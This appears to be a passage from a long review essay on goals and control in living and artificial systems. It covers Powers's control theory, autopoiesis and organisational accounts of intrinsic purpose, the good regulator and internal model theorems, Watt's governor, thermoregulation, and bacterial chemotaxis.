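Cliff Joslyn, a systems theorist who also supported Powers's theory, replied that von Bertalanffy did mention a "target value", although he didn't say where it was. But Joslyn agreed that von Bertalanffy was wrong to call feedback systems closed, because energy flows through them and reference signals and disturbances affect them from outside.

Judging by the heater equation, von Bertalanffy seems to have been partly right. If the reference value is always 20 and the gain is 100, then o = 2,000 − 100p, which is a rule for turning a stimulus into a response, with the feedback loop added separately. The rule stops working when someone turns the dial. A room at 21 degrees needs no heat if the dial is at 20, but it does if the dial is at 23, so the same stimulus leads to different responses. Mary Powers was therefore right on the more important point, because a stimulus-response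 scheme with a loop can describe a control system only if its goal is fixed.

Joslyn argued mainly that control theory is part of systems theory rather than a rival to it. He defined systems theory as the study of how things are organised, whatever they are made of. Control theorists study one kind of organisation, the negative feedback loop, which may consist of nerves, wires or anything else. He compared the relationship to that between organic chemistry and physics. Systems theory in general does not predict how animals behave, but Joslyn thought control theory was the part of it that does.

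William Powers replied that systems theorists had to wait for other people to explain particular systems before they could claim to have known the results all along. He thought that people often make their statements more general to avoid being wrong. Someone who predicts rain tomorrow may be wrong but can learn from the mistake, while someone who predicts only that there will be weather is always right and learns nothing. Similarly, an economist who says that people buy food because they want it has only described what needs explaining. Control theory is supposed to explain how wanting a particular cereal leads to the exact series of movements that gets it off the shelf, even if the first shop has run out.

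Joslyn accepted much of this. He agreed that statements true of all systems, such as that everything has an inside and an outside, are trivial, and said this was why systems theorists quickly move on to more specific kinds of system. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how to classify control theory. Classifying it as systems theory does not help researchers find out what a rat is controlling.

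Joslyn also conceded that self-organisation and chaos cannot explain anything interesting by themselves, but he suspected that self-organisation would help explain where control systems come from. Control theorists had concentrated on how these systems operate once they exist. An engineer can assemble one from parts, but an organism has to grow, and its ancestors had to evolve from things that controlled nothing. Joslyn thought the problem of origin begins long before neurons, because even the simplest organisms have to keep their metabolism far from equilibrium.

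## The view that goals arise from a system's own upkeep

A thermostat can sit unplugged for years and still work when reconnected, but a growing bacterium that loses its energy supply can no longer repair itself, and eventually even sugar cannot revive it. Some philosophers and biologists think that having a goal depends on this difference. They argue that neither an attractor nor a reference signal explains why a state matters to the system that maintains it. On their view, sugar matters to the bacterium because the bacterium would soon cease to exist without it.

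### Jonas's criticism of cybernetics

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made this criticism in the early 1950s. His example, as Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology*, was a torpedo that a human pilot steers towards a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is only an instrument. Jonas argued that if engineers replaced the pilot with a device that detects the ship and moves the rudder, the purpose would still belong to the people who want to sink the ship, not to the device or the torpedo as a whole.

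Powers, who accepted that a device can have a goal that someone else chose, would have disagreed. Replacing the pilot with a device doesn't settle whether the device has the purpose, because a second pilot who took over from the first could certainly have it. Jonas therefore needed a reason to treat the device differently from a second pilot. He argued that devices have no needs, and that cybernetics had no concept of need. An animal that fails to catch its prey may starve, but the torpedo loses nothing by missing the ship and is destroyed if it hits.

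Jonas described the condition of living things as "needful freedom". An organism remains the same organism while constantly replacing its matter, so it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it has to keep finding new ones. He doubted that physics could reveal this. A mathematician who knew every physical fact but had no body would see particles entering and leaving a region and have no reason to regard the organism as one thing. Jonas thought we recognise organisms only because we are alive and know from our own case what it is to need something. Dennett's Martian makes a similar mistake, but Dennett thought the Martian had missed a pattern in the data that an observer could find without being alive.

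### How a cell's parts can work well or badly

Sachs accepts Jonas's view of feedback but argues, against him, that biologists can explain an organism's needs by describing how its parts maintain one another. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have done most to develop this organisational approach. They begin with constraints, which are causes that limit how a process can unfold, as a pipe limits where water can flow. In a bacterium, the membrane keeps molecules together, and each enzyme speeds up only certain reactions. These parts wear out, but the enzymes make new material for the membrane, which keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

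Moreno and Mossio say that a set of constraints has closure if each depends on another in the set and helps to maintain another. Only the constraints form a closed loop; energy and matter still pass through the bacterium, which is why it needs sugar.

A candle flame also helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts the wax that rises up the wick and burns. But the flame does not make the wick, so closure excludes it. Closure also excludes the tank under a running tap, although both systems meet Heylighen's requirement of a continuing energy supply. It is less clear whether closure marks a difference in kind, since the flame produces one of the conditions it depends on and the bacterium produces many of its own, but not the sugar or the pond. Sachs admits in a note that it is not entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn a self-organising system into a self-determining one.

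If a system has closure, its parts can work well or badly. Barandiaran and Rama explain that a part has a function when the rest of the organisation can continue only if the part does something. The liver and lungs, for example, depend on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate. A protein that lets sugar into a bacterium works badly if it lets in too little for the cell to keep up its repairs, which include replacing that protein. Whether the cell continues or falls apart doesn't depend on anyone watching it.

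Barandiaran and Rama think a theory of goals has to allow for failure. If a goal were simply an attractor, whatever state a system ended in would be its goal, so no system could fail, and the main goal of every organism would be to die.

### Varela's change of mind

Varela, who had once joined Maturana in denying that living things have purposes, came to accept this kind of view shortly before his death in 2001. In a paper written for a 1992 conference, Varela (1997) had already treated an organism's identity as the point of reference for its interactions, but he still resisted the word "teleology". Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, quotes emails in which Varela was "still quite suspicious" of the word in June 1999. Six months later he wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology".

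In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) kept the earlier definition of an autopoietic system. A bacterium meets this definition because its enzymes and membrane keep renewing the network that makes them and separate the cell from its surroundings. Weber and Varela argued that such a system has an intrinsic purpose in two forms. The first is to maintain its own identity. The second follows from the first, because things in the surroundings acquire meaning according to how they affect that maintenance.

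A bacterium tumbles until it happens to point towards more sugar, and then it swims forward. Sucrose has the same molecular structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism that can use it. Weber and Varela therefore called this teleology objective, but "not in an absolute sense". It depends on the organism, not on an observer. Similarly, chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and it would poison a dog even if nobody were watching.

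Thompson suggests that Varela's two positions are compatible. A list of the relations that make a cell self-producing contains no goals, as Maturana and Varela said. In Thompson's view, purposes appear only when an actual cell interacts with its environment. Maturana and Varela left it to an observer to connect the cell with its environment, but for Thompson a bacterium makes this connection itself by living on sugar.

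### Di Paolo on doing better or worse

Suppose a bacterium needs 10 units of sugar a minute for its repairs and has 60 units in reserve. If it drifts into water where it can absorb only 8 units a minute, its reserve will last half an hour. Throughout that time it still produces itself completely, so a definition that requires only self-production gives us no reason to say that things are going badly for it. Thompson accepts something close to this, since he counts an organism as adapted as long as it does not disintegrate.

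In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that adaptivity was also necessary. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment when it gets close enough to the limits of what it can survive. It distinguishes tendencies that lead towards those limits from tendencies that lead away, and acts on the difference to avoid crossing them. A bacterium is adaptive if it changes how it swims while it still has some reserve left, but only robust if it merely lasts half an hour on that reserve.

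But the receptors that guide the swimming detect sugar outside the cell, not the size of the reserve. If a chemist adds a molecule that fits the receptors but that the bacterium cannot digest, the bacterium swims towards it and starves. The bacterium has succeeded if its goal is to raise the signal from its receptors, as Powers's theory suggests, but has made a mistake if its goal is to maintain itself. Most people would probably call this a mistake, which counts in favour of the upkeep view, although the receptor signal explains where the bacterium went.

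### Two recent versions

Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour that a nervous system makes possible. They argue that animals maintain a web of habits as well as a body. Repeating a habit makes it more likely to recur, and the habits come to depend on one another. On this account, a goal is a second-order constraint that temporarily shapes the landscape of attractors guiding an animal's movements. The goal need not be reachable, since a migrating bird may still head for a breeding ground that climate change has made unusable. This also suggests how to deal with Taylor's prospector.

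They set three minimal requirements for teleological behaviour. The agent must begin the behaviour in relation to a goal. It must be able to adjust along the way, by compensating for disturbances or trying another strategy. It must also end the behaviour in a way that reflects the goal, by moving on after success, or by persisting or giving up after failure. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale and looks in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, which has some.

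These requirements were not designed for bacteria, and a bacterium meets them only in part. It adjusts by tumbling again when the sugar gets weaker, but it has almost no other strategy to try, and it keeps swimming and tumbling when it reaches the strongest concentration. By this standard, a bacterium has parts that can work well or badly, but its swimming is not fully teleological.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think that much of the confusion comes from conflating four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if it maintains itself in a way that is biased towards remaining viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can rebuild the variables, senses, means of action and norms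 that define its future viability.

A bacterium is autonomous because it replaces its enzymes, and goal-directed because it regulates that work in ways that tend to keep it alive. It is arguably an agent, because it compares the current sugar level with the level a few seconds ago and acts on the trend. A single bacterium is probably not open-ended, although its descendants may evolve a receptor for a new kind of food.

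López-Díaz and Gershenson also stress that closure takes time. An enzyme may act many times a second and last for hours before the cell has to replace it. An investigator who watched a bacterium for only a second could see its parts but miss that they maintain one another, which is the fact its goals are supposed to depend on.

### Albantakis's two simulated agents

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, also looked for goals inside the system, but in how its parts affect one another from moment to moment, whether or not they build one another. In the simulation, simple artificial creatures called animats moved left or right beneath blocks that fell one at a time. An animat scored by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Its brain could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all on-off switches. Fifty separate populations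 evolved for 60,000 generations, and thirteen produced animats with perfect scores.

Albantakis compared two of these brains. In one, signals passed only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, the two hidden elements also affected each other. She measured the difference with integrated information, written Φ, which is roughly how much information about its own past and future a system loses when it is divided into parts in the way that loses the least. The forward-only brain has a Φ of zero, because some part of it receives no influence from the rest. In the other brain, the two hidden elements form a small core with a Φ above zero. The sensors and motors lie outside this core, because the sensors receive no signals from within the brain and the motors send none back into it.

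Both animats performed perfectly and looked as if they were trying to catch small blocks, but only one of their brains contains anything with a boundary of its own. In the other, any boundary is the observer's choice. Albantakis concluded that we cannot infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed. She did not attribute goals even to the integrated animat, because she thought that intrinsic goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms. Its core has at most three, one for each of its two elements and one for the pair.

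The comparison is good evidence that equal success can have very different internal causes. The difference matters for goals only if goals require an integrated whole. In the cybernetic sense, even the forward-only animat has feedback, because its movements change what its sensors detect next. In a simple thermostat, too, signals pass one way through the circuit, and the air of the room closes the loop. Powers could therefore look for a goal in both animats. On Weber and Varela's view, neither has one, because neither produces its own parts and the experimenter chose which blocks they should catch.

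Integration also seems useful but not essential. When the task required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains, but Albantakis notes that a forward-only network could in principle perform any task given enough elements and time.

### Is survival a goal only because we call it one?

A critic of the upkeep view can accept that a bacterium's parts maintain one another and still doubt that this makes survival its goal. A pothole also helps to maintain itself, because water collects in it, freezes, and breaks up more of the road, but nobody thinks that filling it in harms it. Death, like survival, is a result of how the bacterium works, and perhaps people call survival the goal only because they value their own.

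Defenders answer that survival helps explain the bacterium in a way that death does not. The protein that lets in sugar is there today partly because similar proteins let in sugar yesterday, which kept the cell able to make more of them. No part of the bacterium is there because it helped the cell to die. Mossio and Bich, whom Sachs quotes, hold that a system's teleology is intrinsic when its activity contributes in this way to the conditions that make the activity possible. This is a good reason to choose survival over death as the bacterium's goal, so the choice is not a stipulation. But it does not show that survival is *good* for the bacterium, because, as the pothole example shows, we can explain why something persists without showing that it has an interest in persisting.

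Weber and Varela tried to close this gap by following Jonas. On his view, we know from experience that we want to go on living, and we can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward called this approach "an antiscientific anthropomorphism", because it extends the human case to everything alive. Sachs agrees that a scientific research programme should do without it.

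Thompson defends Jonas and goes further, arguing that nobody could derive the concept of an organism from a purely physical, observer-independent description. Only someone with a living body could have the concept. Even if he is right, his argument concerns who can recognise a goal, not whether the goal exists. A dog's tooth can hurt even if a person who has never had toothache fails to notice. Biologists could also still agree with one another, since they all have the living bodies that Thompson says the concept requires.

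Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, argue that supporters and critics often address different problems. One is whether treating organisms as goal-directed improves biological explanations. The other is how natural purposes would change our conception of nature and of ourselves. The account of the sugar protein may solve the first problem even if it leaves the second unsolved.

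### Goals that endanger their holder

When a virus infects them, some bacteria destroy themselves before it can multiply, which protects neighbouring cells that are often close relatives. Philosophers who define a part's function by what natural selection favoured can explain this easily, because the relatives carry the same genes. It is harder to explain if the bacterium's basic goal is to maintain itself. A defender of this view could say that the self-maintaining system is the colony, but the colony may have no membrane and no closure of its own, and it would be suspicious to enlarge the system only in cases the theory would otherwise get wrong.

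Jonas denied that survival alone was the standard. If permanence were all that mattered, he wrote, life should not have started, and one has to ask what lasts. Barandiaran and Rama's account is more definite about what lasts in people. A mountaineer who risks death on a climb may be maintaining a way of life made up of training, friendships and skills that depend on one another. They also compare a single isolated habit to a parasite, which fits a smoker whose craving persists at the expense of everything else. But people have so many habits that a theorist could probably find one that almost any action helps to maintain. The account would then explain almost anything a person did, unless an investigator identified the web of habits beforehand.

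### Thermostats, robots and built cells

On the upkeep view, a thermostat has no goal of its own, because keeping the room at 20 degrees does nothing to maintain the thermostat. Its purpose comes from its owner. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, criticises cybernetics and other fields for blurring this distinction by modelling the purposes of organisms on those of artefacts. A drawback of the distinction is that working and broken thermostats both lack goals, even though only the working one corrects the temperature. Defenders can accept that the working thermostat regulates temperature but reserve the word "goal" for regulation that the regulator needs in order to exist.

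A robot that finds a socket when its battery runs low is harder to classify. It acts to keep itself working, but a factory made its parts, and they stay intact when the battery is flat. If it could also make and replace its own sensors, wheels and circuits, there would be little reason under this view to deny that it has goals of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that intrinsic purpose alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine.

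Chemists have not yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. If they built one to produce a drug, producing the drug would be the chemists' goal. The cell would still have to replace its membrane and enzymes to keep existing, so on the upkeep view, maintaining itself would be the cell's own goal. The two goals could conflict if making the drug used up material the cell needed for repairs.

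## Is a reference signal more than an equilibrium?

On the upkeep view, neither a thermostat nor a spring has a goal of its own. Powers thought a thermostat does have a goal, because it contains a reference signal. For his view to hold, a reference signal must differ physically from an ordinary resting position, and there is no such difference in the basic equations.

Suppose one end of a spring is fixed to a wall, and the free end rests at position x₀. When the free end is at x, the spring exerts the force

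F = K(x₀ − x),

where K is its stiffness. The heater in Powers's kind of control loop follows the rule o = G(r − p), which is the same equation with different letters. The resting position takes the place of the reference value, and stiffness takes the place of gain.

Imagine two sealed boxes, each with a handle. One contains a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. The other contains a position sensor, a circuit and a motor that pushes back with 100 newtons for every metre of error, the handle's distance from a reference position. A steady push of 10 newtons moves either handle 10 centimetres, and either handle returns when the push ends. A stiffer spring would move less, just as a higher gain would leave a smaller error. As long as the reference stays fixed, someone who only pushes on the handles may be unable to tell which box contains the spring.

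Behaviour does not reveal the size of a reference signal either. The circuit responds only to the difference between two signals, so adding the same constant to both has no effect:

(r + c) − (p + c) = r − p.

If a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too high and its dial is at 25, it keeps the room at 20, as an accurate thermostat set to 20 would. An engineer could instead make the sensor read 20 degrees too low and set the reference signal to zero. The thermostat would still keep the room at 20, even if the engineer then removed the wire that carried the signal. Someone with a thermometer can therefore measure the reference state, but cannot tell from it how large the reference signal is, or whether there is one.

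### Energy, amplification and adjustment

The source of energy, which Rosenblueth and Wiener relied on in 1950, is one possible difference, but a tank under a running tap has an energy supply and no reference signal. The motor in the original box has a battery, while a spring can give back only the energy that somebody put into it, yet the two behave alike. The difference in energy source can show up in behaviour if the circuit instead keeps increasing the motor's force for as long as any error remains. Under a steady push of 10 newtons, the handle then yields at first but returns all the way to x₀ while the push continues. A spring cannot do this, because it exerts no force at x₀.

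Another possible difference is amplification, which Powers used to explain why organisms control their environments and not the reverse. In his discussion of Powers's equations on Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen points out that the two halves of a control loop otherwise have the same mathematical form. If someone turns the diagram upside down, the reference becomes the disturbance and the action becomes the perception. (A sign error in the printed equations makes the feedback positive, but correcting it does not affect this point.)

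In a thermostat, a tiny current controls a furnace that gives out thousands of watts, and the furnace affects the sensor only through the air of the room. A spring has no such one-way connection, since it pushes on a hand as hard as the hand pushes on it. Amplification therefore distinguishes thermostats from springs, but it does not show that a system has a reference signal. A flush tank also amplifies, since a slight movement of its float controls a large flow of water, but it has no reference signal.

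The remaining candidate is a reference that can change separately from the rest of the loop. A thermostat's dial sets such a reference, and a child can turn it just as easily when the furnace is at full power as when it is off. A spring seems to have one too, because moving its fixed end by 5 centimetres moves x₀ by 5 centimetres, but if the spring is holding a load of 10 newtons, whoever moves the fixed end has to supply those 10 newtons.

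Gary Cziko, an educational psychologist, described a demonstration of this on CSGnet in 1992. He bought a radio-control set for model cars and attached rubber bands to the arms of its two small motors. With the transmitter or receiver off, he could turn the arms by hand through about 90 degrees. With both on, the arms resisted. Someone could pull hard on a rubber band while Cziko worked the transmitter, and the arms still moved almost exactly as he directed, though his hand supplied hardly any of the force.

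Adjustment and amplification together give a reasonable test. A reference signal is a quantity that can change independently, takes little energy to change, and brings the controlled variable with it despite disturbances. This is close to what Flint calls retargetability. A device has or lacks this physical property whether or not anyone describes it.

The test raises a problem for Powers. Suppose one thermostat has a dial and another has the offset built into its sensor, and both keep their rooms at 20 degrees whatever the weather. If a goal is a reference signal, only the thermostat with the dial has a goal. Powers could reply that the other has a reference signal of zero. But then every negative feedback loop automatically has a reference signal, and we learn nothing from finding one that we didn't already know from the reference state.

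### Joslyn's question about architecture

In the 1994 argument on CSGnet, Cliff Joslyn distinguished the phenomenon of control from the negative feedback loop that Powers used to explain it, and asked whether each implies the other. He suspected that they do. He thought this would be an important result of systems theory if true, because a phenomenon would require one particular organisation whatever the parts were made of.

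Powers replied that, as far as he knew, only a comparison with an internal reference could explain how organisms reliably produce the same results in varying circumstances. But he wrote that "neither we nor any other person knows" whether another kind of system would do as well. He also thought it a platitude that a phenomenon requires a particular architecture.

Joslyn disagreed that it was a platitude to say control requires negative feedback. There are many ways to light a room or build a machine that adds, so it would be surprising if there were only one way to control something. He also thought the claim could be tested by finding control systems, opening them up, and checking whether they contain negative feedback.

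Someone who applied the test by opening a flush tank would find negative feedback, as Joslyn expected, but no separate representation of the intended water level. Powers's description of the architecture is therefore too specific to cover everything that keeps a variable steady.

Some tasks do not even require feedback. Suppose a heater with output o always keeps a room o degrees warmer than the outdoor temperature d. If the heater measures d and sets o to 20 − d, the room stays at exactly 20 degrees, although the heater never senses the room's temperature. This is feedforward control, in which the heater responds to the disturbance (the outdoor temperature) instead of its effect on the room. It fails if someone opens a window or the heater wears out, because the heater cannot detect the error.

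Cells may use feedforward too. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains that a cell's return to its original activity after a stimulus can indicate either feedback or feedforward. In the feedforward version, a stimulus directly raises the output but also raises the level of a suppressor, which lowers the output. Suppose the output equals the stimulus divided by the suppressor level, and that level slowly becomes proportional to the stimulus. If the stimulus doubles, the output doubles at first and then returns to its old value, although no part of the cell has compared the output with anything.

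### What the good regulator theorem proves

Two theorems seem to offer a more general answer to Joslyn's question. Roger Conant and Ashby proved one of them in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but the result is narrower than the title. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem applies to a regulator that is as simple as possible among those that minimise the entropy of the outcomes.

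An example shows why simplicity matters. A room has two identical heaters and needs neither on mild days, one on cold days, and both on freezing days. On cold days, one regulator always uses the left heater, while another picks one at random. Both keep the room equally steady. The first has one response to each kind of weather, and this kind of mapping is all that Conant and Ashby meant by a model. The second has no such mapping, so the theorem has to exclude it as needlessly complicated.

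Low entropy means only that outcomes vary little. A heater that keeps a room at 5 degrees all winter achieves zero entropy, just like one that keeps it at 20, so the theorem cannot identify which temperature is the goal. It doesn't require feedback either, because a regulator that responds only to the weather can satisfy it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

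Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator but gives the observer a larger role. The observer first chooses a "good set" of states in which the system and its environment should remain. The system is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the two never leave that set. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can consistently interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

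A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The room then goes from 19 to 20 to 21 and back. If the heater is on at the start of a minute, the room is at 19 or 20, and if it is off, the room is at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change correctly with each new reading.

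The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief the observer ascribes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and do not think we should take them very seriously. They hold that the dynamics are physical and testable, but the observer supplies the good set. Their theorem therefore starts from a goal someone has already chosen. It also does not separate controllers from springs, because a spring that keeps a gate within a certain range is a good regulator too.

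One can accept Conant and Ashby's theorem and still deny that purpose plays any part. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem while arguing for a view of intelligence as "non-purposeful good regulation".

### What the internal model principle proves

*Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes a result that the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976 about linear systems whose rules do not change over time. To regulate such a system exactly despite uncertainty about its properties, a feedback controller must contain a model of the external signals it deals with.

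The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose a heater has to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees. It must supply 20 degrees of warming when the outdoor temperature is 0, and 25 degrees when the outdoor temperature is −5. Once the room has settled, the error is zero in both cases. If the heater responded only to the present error, its output would be the same in both, so it also needs a quantity that can keep different values while the error is zero.

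An integrator provides one. It adds up the error over time, which in this case means that

do/dt = k(r − p).

With an integrator, the warming increases while the room is too cold, decreases while it is too hot, and stops changing only when p = r. Powers's proportional heater always left the room slightly too cold, but the integrator brings it to exactly 20 in both kinds of weather. The motor that brought its handle all the way back to x₀ also used an integrator.

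An integrator counts as a model of a constant signal because its value stays constant when the error is zero. Sepulchre and colleagues point out that it needs no calibration. But if the outdoor temperature follows a daily cycle, exact control requires something inside the controller that can generate the same cycle. They consider exact copies of complicated signals unrealistic, and suggest that some systems need only get the timing of particular events right. In one of their examples, experimenters stimulated a neuron 25 times with the same irregular current, and it fired at nearly the same moments each time.

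The principle doesn't show that a controller needs a separate reference signal. When it is −5 outdoors, the integrator in the heater stores 25, the warming needed to counter the weather. The goal of 20 could still be an offset in the sensor. The principle also doesn't apply to approximate control, since a proportional heater with high gain has no integrator and works well enough for most purposes. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), extending the principle to nonlinear systems requires further assumptions about smoothness and stability.

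*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle. One is that the controller stops responding to the system once the system has reached the target, which is false of a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. Another is that, once everything has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system, which the paper describes as hard to justify in practice. The paper also stresses that the "model" in this version is a mapping in the description of the system, not necessarily a mechanism inside it. In the simple linear case, however, an engineer can find the integrator inside the controller.

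### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor, with its spinning, weighted arms, has become a test case in a dispute about representation. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted it with an imaginary governor that measures an engine's speed, compares this with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, without this sequence of steps. Van Gelder concluded that the angle does not represent the speed, partly because the arms lag behind while the speed is changing, so the two correspond only when the engine runs steadily.

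The philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed, because the arms respond to the speed and the linkage uses their angle to set the valve, which is why Watt put them there. His reply seems right, since a thermometer also lags when the temperature changes, and we still say that it represents the temperature. But this shows only that the governor has a sensed signal. It doesn't show that the governor also represents the *desired* speed.

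The mechanics of the arms show where the desired speed comes from. At a steady speed, arms of length l hang at an angle θ from the vertical such that

ω² = g/(l cos θ),

where ω is the spindle's speed of rotation and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are half a metre long, they hang at 30 degrees when the spindle makes about 45 turns a minute, at 45 degrees when it makes 50, and at 60 degrees when it makes 60. Suppose the linkage holds the valve fully open at 30 degrees, half open at 45 and shut at 60. An engine with a heavy load needs a lot of steam and settles near 45 turns a minute, while an engine with almost no load settles near 60. The governor is thus a proportional controller, with an error that depends on the load.

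The desired speed therefore depends on gravity, the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage. The weight of the balls has no effect in this simplified version, because it cancels out of the equation. A mechanic could adjust the linkage so that the valve is half open at 50 degrees instead of 45, which would raise the speed at half load from 50 turns a minute to about 53. But Watt's governor needs no reference signal, and no part of it carries one for 50 turns a minute. The balls respond to speed in the same way whatever the linkage. In some later governors, a spring that presses against the spinning weights provides a reference signal. An operator can tighten the spring with a screw, and the engine speeds up until the force from the weights matches the force from the spring.

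### Body temperature

Physiologists have often described the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, as a thermostat that compares body temperature with a set point near 37 degrees. Andrej Romanovsky rejected this picture in *Thermoregulation: Some Concepts Have Changed* (2007). He argued that shivering, sweating, changes in skin blood flow, and behaviour such as moving into the shade each belong to a loop with its own sensory input and threshold. Body temperature settles where their effects balance. He therefore preferred the term "balance point" to "set point".

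In 1970, Evelyn Satinoff and Joel Rutstein found evidence for separate loops. After they damaged part of the hypothalamus in rats, the rats could not keep warm in the cold by bodily responses alone, but they could still do so by pressing a bar to turn on a heat lamp. If a single comparison with a set point had controlled both kinds of response, the damage should have impaired both.

It is hard to distinguish a set point from a balance point by measuring temperature and heat production. Suppose one loop produces 100 watts for each degree by which the body is below 36, and another produces 300 watts for each degree by which it is below 37. While both are active, their total output is

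100(36 − T) + 300(37 − T) = 400(36.75 − T).

A single loop with a set point of 36.75 would produce the same behaviour, although 36.75 appears nowhere in the body. Similarly, two springs attached to the same handle behave like one spring.

Fever seems to favour a set point, because the body's different defences against cold all increase together. But several loops would also shift together if they responded to the same chemical, such as prostaglandin E2, which the body makes during an infection. In 2007, Michael Lazarus and colleagues removed one of its receptors from a small part of the hypothalamus in mice, and the mice largely lost their ability to develop a fever. Prostaglandin E2 comes close to meeting the test for a reference signal, since a tiny amount changes the temperature that the body defends. However, it raises that temperature, and its role in fever does not show that a separate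 signal specifies the normal 37 degrees.

A change in gain is easily mistaken for a change in set point, as in torpor, when some mammals save energy by letting their bodies cool. In *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice* (2016), Genshiro Sunagawa and Masayo Takahashi modelled heat production in fasting mice as H(T_R − T_B), which again has the same form as the equation for a spring. T_B is body temperature, T_R is a theoretical set point, and H is the gain, or how sensitive heat production is to a fall in body temperature. They estimated that H fell by 91.5 per cent during torpor, while T_R fell by only 3.79 degrees.

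To see how much each change matters, suppose that T_R is normally 37 degrees, that the surroundings are at 10, and that H is normally 20 times the rate at which the body loses heat for each degree above its surroundings. The body then settles at (20 × 37 + 10)/21, or 35.7 degrees. With these invented starting values, the estimated changes have the following effects:

| Change | Body temperature |
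|---|---|
| None | 35.7 |
| T_R falls by 3.79 degrees | 32.1 |
| H falls by 91.5 per cent | 27.0 |
| Both | 24.6 |

The loss of sensitivity cools the mouse much more than the change in set point does. Someone who saw only the mouse's low body temperature might conclude that its set point had fallen by about 11 degrees.

In 2020, Tohru Takahashi and colleagues reported that activating a group of neurons in the hypothalamus put mice into a long-lasting state resembling hibernation. They fitted the same kind of equation and estimated that both the sensitivity and the theoretical set point (T_R) had fallen, so the mice were still regulating their body temperature to some extent, but at a lower level. This is strong evidence that certain neurons can change the reference state. But T_R is the temperature at which a fitted line reaches zero heat production, a state no living mouse reaches, and several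 feedback loops acting together could produce the same line. Researchers have therefore only inferred a reference signal for normal body temperature.

### Bacterial chemotaxis and built controllers

When the concentration of an attractant such as a nutrient rises, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* tumbles less often and so swims longer in the same direction. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier level, however high the new concentration is. Biologists call this exact adaptation. It lets the bacterium keep detecting changes instead of responding continually to an environment that is rich everywhere.

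Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism. Receptors on the cell switch between an active state, which promotes tumbling, and an inactive one. An attractant makes them less active. One enzyme makes them more active by adding small chemical groups called methyl groups, and works at a constant rate. Another enzyme removes the groups, but only from active receptors. In a simplified version, the number of receptors with a methyl group, E, changes at the rate

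dE/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K_b + A),

where A is the receptors' total activity, V_R and V_B are the maximum rates of the two enzymes, and K_b is a constant. The number of modified receptors stops changing when

A = K_b V_R/(V_B − V_R).

Suppose V_R is 1, V_B is 3 and K_b is 10. The activity settles at 5, where the second enzyme removes methyl groups at a rate of 3 × 5/15 = 1, as fast as the first adds them. If an attractant lowers the activity to 2, the removal rate falls to 3 × 2/12 = 0.5, so methyl groups accumulate until the activity is back at 5. The concentration of the attractant does not appear in the formula, so the activity returns to the same value at any concentration.

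In their fuller simulation, Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved all the rates and enzyme concentrations. More than 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. The value the activity returned to was much less robust. In the simplified example, doubling V_R from 1 to 2 raises that value from 5 to 20. Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this difference in living bacteria by changing the concentrations of the proteins involved. The steady behaviour and the time taken to adapt varied a lot, but the precision of adaptation did not.

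*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) identified this mechanism as integral feedback. The methyl groups act as a memory, because their number depends on how far and for how long the activity has been away from its steady value. This memory is the integrator we would expect from the internal model principle, and it is made of identifiable molecules. However, *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough.

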